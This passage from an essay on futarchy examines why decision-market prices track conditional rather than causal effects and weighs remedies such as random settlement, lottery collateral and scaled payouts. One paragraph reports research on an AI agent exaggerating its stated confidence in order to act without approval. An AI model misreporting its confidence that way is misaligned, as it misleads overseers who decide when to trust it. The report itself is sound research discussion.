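(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and the probability of good times given rejection is 0.2. The difference between the two contracts is

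E[U|approve] − E[U|reject] = 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.1 = +0.2

while the causal effect of approval is −0.1. The market would build the bull. A bailout that raises welfare by 0.1 has the opposite problem if traders associate bailouts with crises. With approval probabilities of 0.2 in good times and 0.8 in bad times, the difference is −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, and the market rejects a helpful policy.

The critic calls such beliefs superstitions and thinks they can sustain themselves. A trader who priced the bull by its causal effect would lose money, because she would sell approval contracts that pay out mostly in good times. Informed traders would also benefit from the superstition, because someone who privately learns that a slump is coming can bet on the contract that is likely to remain valid in a slump, instead of tying up money in both. The critic concedes that the distortion shrinks when everyone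 has good information about the economy. It is greatest when information is noisy and scattered among many people, which is also when an institution would most want a market.

The model takes the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 as given, but under futarchy they have to result from the prices. If traders know only that good and bad times are equally likely, the approval contract is priced 0.2 higher than the rejection contract whatever the true state of the economy. The institution then always approves the bull, so approval is no longer evidence about the economy. For approval to remain evidence, the prices must move with traders' private information about the economy. But if the prices are public, other traders can learn from them. Suppose the prices convince a trader that good times are 80% likely. She should expect good times with that probability whether or not the institution builds the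 bull, so she should value the approval contract at 0.1 less than the rejection contract and trade accordingly.

One kind of superstition can persist even when prices are public. Suppose welfare without the bull is 1 in good times and 0.5 in bad times, and the institution always approves. The approval contract is worth 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. Traders believe a rejection would mean that someone had discovered a coming slump and that the chance of good times was only 20%, so they price the rejection contract at 0.6. The market refunds every bet on rejection, so nobody finds out that 0.6 is too low. The causal prices in Newcomb's problem could persist for the same reason.

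A trader who thinks the belief is groundless can break the pattern by bidding the price of the rejection contract above 0.65. The institution will then reject the bull, and her contracts will pay 0.75 on average. She needs enough money to keep buying from everyone who sells because they take her bids as a sign of bad news.

The correlation can last more easily if traders see the prices too late to react, as in a single round of sealed bids. Each bidder then has to guess what approval would reveal about the others' information.

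## Ways to make the market estimate causal effects

Hanson's easiest remedies for decision selection bias are to let insiders trade, fix a clear decision time and offer "wait" as an option. These have drawbacks. A board member who is free to trade can bet on the share price after a dismissal and then vote whichever way wins her bets. If the deadline is announced, a manipulator knows exactly when to push the price. Where these measures are not enough, Hanson's stronger remedy is to make some decisions at random.

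### Rejecting some proposals at random

In a 2006 article that *Decision Selection Bias* quotes, Hanson imagines a decision maker who rolls two dice and, if both show a one, flips a coin to decide whether to change policy. Traders can then bet on what will happen if the dice show two ones and the coin selects a particular option. Two ones come up once in 36 rolls on average, and the coin selects the worse of the two options half the time. If the better option would add $10 to a company's share price, the scheme costs about 14 cents a share on average.

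Hanson is still concerned that the coin sometimes imposes a change that nobody wanted. Cancelling a change at random should do less harm than imposing one, so he suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens when proposals are not adopted. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random.

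The Bronze Bull example shows that the reader was right. The statue lowers welfare by 0.1 but passes mostly in good times. Suppose the institution randomly rejects 5% of the statues it would have approved, and rejection contracts settle after every rejection. The probability of good times given rejection rises only from 20% to about 23%, and the approval contract still trades about 0.19 above the rejection contract. If rejection contracts instead settle only after random rejections, good times are 80% likely under both contracts, because the randomly rejected statues would otherwise have passed. The approval contract then trades 0.1 below the rejection contract, which is the statue's true effect.

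In this version, if the market rejects a proposal, there is no approval for the lottery to overturn, so neither contract settles and a mistaken rejection can last. The critic who devised the Bronze Bull adds that whether a decision counts as a rejection depends partly on wording. For example, a government that rejects a stimulus package has in effect adopted a policy of letting firms fail.

### Random decisions and random settlement

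An institution can use a coin in two ways. Under random decisions, the coin determines a fraction ε of choices, the market determines the rest, and bets on all of them count. Under random settlement, only bets on choices determined by the coin count, and the market refunds the others.

Random decisions dilute the confounding without removing it. In the Bronze Bull model, the probability of approval in good times becomes 0.8 × (1 − ε) + 0.5 × ε, and in bad times 0.2 × (1 − ε) + 0.5 × ε. With good and bad times equally likely, the gap between the contracts is

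E[U|approve] − E[U|reject] = 0.5 × 0.6 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 = 0.2 − 0.3ε

At ε = 5% the harmful statue still leads by 0.185. It loses only when ε exceeds two thirds, and by then the coin alone approves it in a third of cases. The critic also expects political fights to shift to what gets on the agenda, since any listed proposal could pass by luck.

Random settlement works with a much smaller ε. In Dynomight's version, the institution rolls a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19 it refunds all bets and decides however it likes. On a 20 the bets stand and a coin makes the decision. A trader who buys a contract on option a at price q expects to gain

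P(coin chooses a) × (E[U|coin chooses a] − q)

A fair coin is independent of the economy, the board's secrets and everything else that came before it, so E[U|coin chooses a] equals E[U|do(a)]. When traders push the price towards the value of the bet, they therefore push it towards the causal expected value. Approval of the bull then trades 0.1 below rejection.

The same design makes the market take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee what the market will favour but not how the coin will land. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. The coin flip is independent of the box's contents, so the one-box contract is worth $1,000 × p and the two-box contract is worth $1 more. The market therefore favours taking both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and the opaque box is empty 99% of the time. The contract prices are then about $10 and $11, and the institution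 receives about $11,000 on average. With the usual called-off bets, it would have received $990,000 on average. If the predictor can also foresee the coin flip, the coin's choice is evidence about the box's contents, and the prices return to $990 and $11.

If officials regularly follow causal prices, the estimates need not become conditional again, provided that traders care only about their bets, because no bet settles on a decision that the prices influenced. For such traders, this answers the critic's objection that nobody can act on causal prices because traders must price in the officials' behavior. Following the prices does, however, give people with a stake in the decision a reason to manipulate them.

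### Cheap manipulation and unprofitable honesty

In the critic's example, two firms compete for a government contract. Pork, Inc. would do a worse job than Honest Little Guy but has more money. A coin flip decides 1% of cases, and bets settle only in those cases. In the other 99%, bets are refunded and officials choose the firm with the higher price four times out of five. If Pork bets enough to keep its own price higher, it usually wins the contract. It loses money on its bets only when the coin flip selects Pork, which happens 0.5% of the time.

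The critic calculates that Pork could lose about 160 times the contract's value on that rare occasion and still come out ahead. That figure counts the whole contract as a gain from manipulation, though officials would have chosen Pork one time in five anyway. Counting only the extra chance of winning lowers the figure to about 119 times, which is still an enormous sum to bet against.

Honest traders, by contrast, have little incentive to correct small pricing errors. Suppose a trader knows that a $100 contract on Honest Little Guy is worth $110. The bet has a 0.5% chance of settling, so she expects to gain 5 cents, but tying up $100 for two weeks loses her about 15 cents in interest at 4% a year. The trade would earn more than the interest only if the contract were underpriced by more than about $31.

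One commenter first suggested letting traders bet without tying up money. The critic answered that traders who lose may fail to pay, and that demanding security against this ties up money again. The commenter then proposed "lottery collateral", claims that pay $1 only if the lottery activates the bet. At odds of 0.5%, each claim should cost half a cent, so the honest trader can secure her $100 purchase for 50 cents. If the bet goes ahead, the claims pay the $100 she owes and she receives a contract worth $110. She still expects to gain 5 cents, but now on an outlay of 50 cents, so even a 16-cent error is worth correcting. The seller of these claims need not worry that buyers know more than it does, since a public lottery decides whether the claims pay. It could also hold smaller reserves by selling claims on many markets whose lotteries rarely come up together. This seems to answer the objection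 about tied-up money, if anyone is willing to run such a business.

*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (Bailey 2025) proposes abolishing refunds instead. A single market sells four kinds of share, one for each combination of option A or B with a good or bad outcome. A ratio of prices gives the conditional probability, as with Hanson's assets on troop movements and war. A trader who buys at 50% and sells at 75% can withdraw her original stake immediately. Her profit is in shares that pay if the institution chooses A, which she can also sell. With called-off bets, she would have to leave the profit in the market until the decision. A commenter argues that manipulation is also riskier when no losing bet gets cancelled. These are advantages for traders, but the market still estimates P(good|A), so the confounding remains.

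### No payout formula does it alone

Dynomight has a theorem that changing the payout formula can't replace lotteries as a way to make traders bid their causal estimates. Suppose a trader pays x for a contract, the market closes at price y, and the outcome is z. The contract pays f(x, y, z), where f can be any formula that refunds x when y is below a threshold c. No such formula makes every trader's bid reveal the value of z she would expect if the institution went ahead regardless of the price.

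For example, suppose two traders are betting on whether a bent coin will land heads. The operator flips it only if the market closes at 50 cents or more, and both traders give that a 50% chance. They agree about everything that would follow in that case, including a 60% chance of heads. But if the market closes below 50 cents, one thinks the coin would have a 20% chance of landing heads if it were flipped anyway, and the other thinks 40%. Their overall estimates are therefore 40% and 50%. Since they disagree only about cases in which they get their money back, the contract is worth the same to both under any payout formula, and they will bid the same.

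Dynomight first assumed only that the two traders expect the same average outcome when the bet stands. A commenter pointed out that this is too weak, because a payout can depend on more than the average. The corrected proof assumes that the traders agree on the joint distribution of closing price and outcome when the bet stands.

Another commenter replied that futarchy does not need accurate prices, only the highest price on the best option. The theorem covers a single contract with a fixed threshold, but in a market with two options, prices also depend on what traders believe about the alternative. Dynomight answered with the two-coin example, in which traders pay more for the worse coin. The commenter responded that buying the worse coin is profitable only if enough other traders will find out what it is. If too few are investigating, investigating becomes the better strategy. This argument,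 like Soares's reply, fails if the market might close before anyone finds out. The theorem does not rule out lotteries, because a lottery can let a bet stand even when its price is low.

### Decision rules that reward honest forecasts

Economists and computer scientists have mostly studied whether experts will report what they believe, which is a different problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash et al., 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to report agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company will choose the option with the better final forecast and use a standard formula, the quadratic score, to pay her for improving that option's forecast.

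If she is honest, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved that forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but also says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and she expects to earn 2/9. She loses nothing by lying about wind because nobody will test that forecast, and the company ends up with the worse investment. Othman and Sandholm found this kind of manipulation.

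Chen and colleagues prove that strict incentives for honesty require a decision rule that gives every option some chance, because nobody can test forecasts about options that are never taken. The institution must also divide the payment for a forecast about the chosen option by the probability of choosing that option. A forecast about an option with a 5% chance then pays 20 times as much when that option is chosen, so every forecast counts equally on average.

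Suppose the company takes the top option with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%. The expert now expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, whichever option is on top. Lying about wind costs her more than that, 8/25 on average. *Securities Based Decision Markets* shows how to get the same result with ordinary trading. Traders get no refund on the contracts they buy, and a contract on the option taken pays out in inverse proportion to that option's probability. Traders don't need to know these probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that none is zero.

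The theorem concerns honesty. It assumes experts already have a forecast of what each action would lead to, and does not specify whether that forecast is conditional or causal. But the scaled payments also remove confounding if the institution chooses by lottery and the odds depend only on the final prices. When prices go against the Bronze Bull, as they tend to in bad times, the institution approves it only 5% of the time, but approval contracts then pay 20 times as much. Bad times therefore count as much as good times in the contract's price, and the statue loses with a 5% lottery instead of a 67% one. In Bailey's coin market, these contracts would have been worth 60 cents for coin A and 59 cents for coin B, even before the reveal. In Newcomb's problem, they would again lead the institution to take both boxes, unless the predictor could foresee the lottery.

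The drawback is that the institution must sometimes take an option that the market has just rated worse. It can do so with only a small probability, but Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, note that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the institution to large losses. If it takes an option with a probability of one in a thousand, it may have to pay out a thousand times the ordinary amount. The guarantee of honesty also covers only the payment for the current forecast, so an expert who can report again later may gain by misleading the others first and correcting them afterwards.

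Scaled payments do not neutralise a forecaster who wants a particular decision for its own sake, as Pork does. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies a related case, in which an AI agent must report its confidence before acting and may act alone only if the reported confidence is high enough. An agent that values acting alone will exaggerate its confidence when the benefit outweighs the penalty for inaccuracy. According to the paper, the randomised remedy is unavailable here because the designer does not pay the reward for getting approval and so cannot rescale it. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real decisions with market-like mechanisms as a hard problem.

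### Asking for less

An institution that refuses to randomise can ask a single expert which option to take. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out how to pay her so that she recommends the best option and reports honestly on what it will achieve. They prove that such payments can give her a strict incentive to reveal the best option and its expected utility, but nothing more about the outcome.

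Paying her for any further accuracy would tempt her towards predictable options. Suppose the best option has four equally likely outcomes, while a bad option has only one possible outcome. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 1/4 on average for the best option and 1 for the bad one, so she would recommend the bad one.

The payments that work amount to giving or selling an expert shares in the project. Suppose the institution offers one share at $1, another at $2, and so on. An expert who expects each share to pay $7.50 will buy seven, which reveals roughly what she thinks the project is worth. Owning the shares also makes her want the project to succeed. With several experts, the institution must not let anyone sell shares short, since a short seller profits when the project goes badly.

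This result is also about honesty, and it leaves the choice of decision theory to the expert. Unlike a small trader, an expert whose advice is always followed chooses what the institution does. In Newcomb's problem, an expert with shares would recommend taking one box if she is an evidentialist and both if she is a causalist. The shares give her no reason to change her mind in either case.

Wang and Pfeiffer propose a method without lotteries. The company keeps private a clue about how well each product would do, such as its own test results, and pays experts for predicting the clue. The clue is the same whichever product the company launches, so nobody gains by steering the choice. In simulations, learning agents paid this way did about as well as a statistical model that had all their information. The clue must be independent of what the experts know and have a known relation to success.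 If that relation is itself confounded, the confounding will remain even if the experts answer honestly.

### Whether to want causal estimates

The critic thinks policy is an inherently causal domain, so even people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem should want causal estimates. A country that adopts policies because they work will do better than one that adopts them because they accompany good times. The critic makes an exception for cryptocurrency, where value depends largely on confidence, so approving a bull might itself raise a token's price. But then approval causes the rise, so a causalist would approve the bull too.

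The Bronze Bull is a weak argument against evidential decision theory itself. An evidentialist government that already knew everything the market knew about the economy would learn nothing more from approving the statue, so it would reject it. Such a government has good reason to want a lottery, because the causal estimates a lottery produces would be closer to its own conditional expectations than the prices of called-off bets are.

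The two theories still disagree about Newcomb's problem, where random settlement costs the institution about $979,000 on average, but only if the market is designed after the predictor has guessed. In that case a causalist will favour random settlement and say that the money was never available to an institution whose box was already empty. If she designs the market before the guess, her choice of called-off bets causes the predictor to expect one-boxing and fill the box, so causal decision theory recommends called-off bets too.
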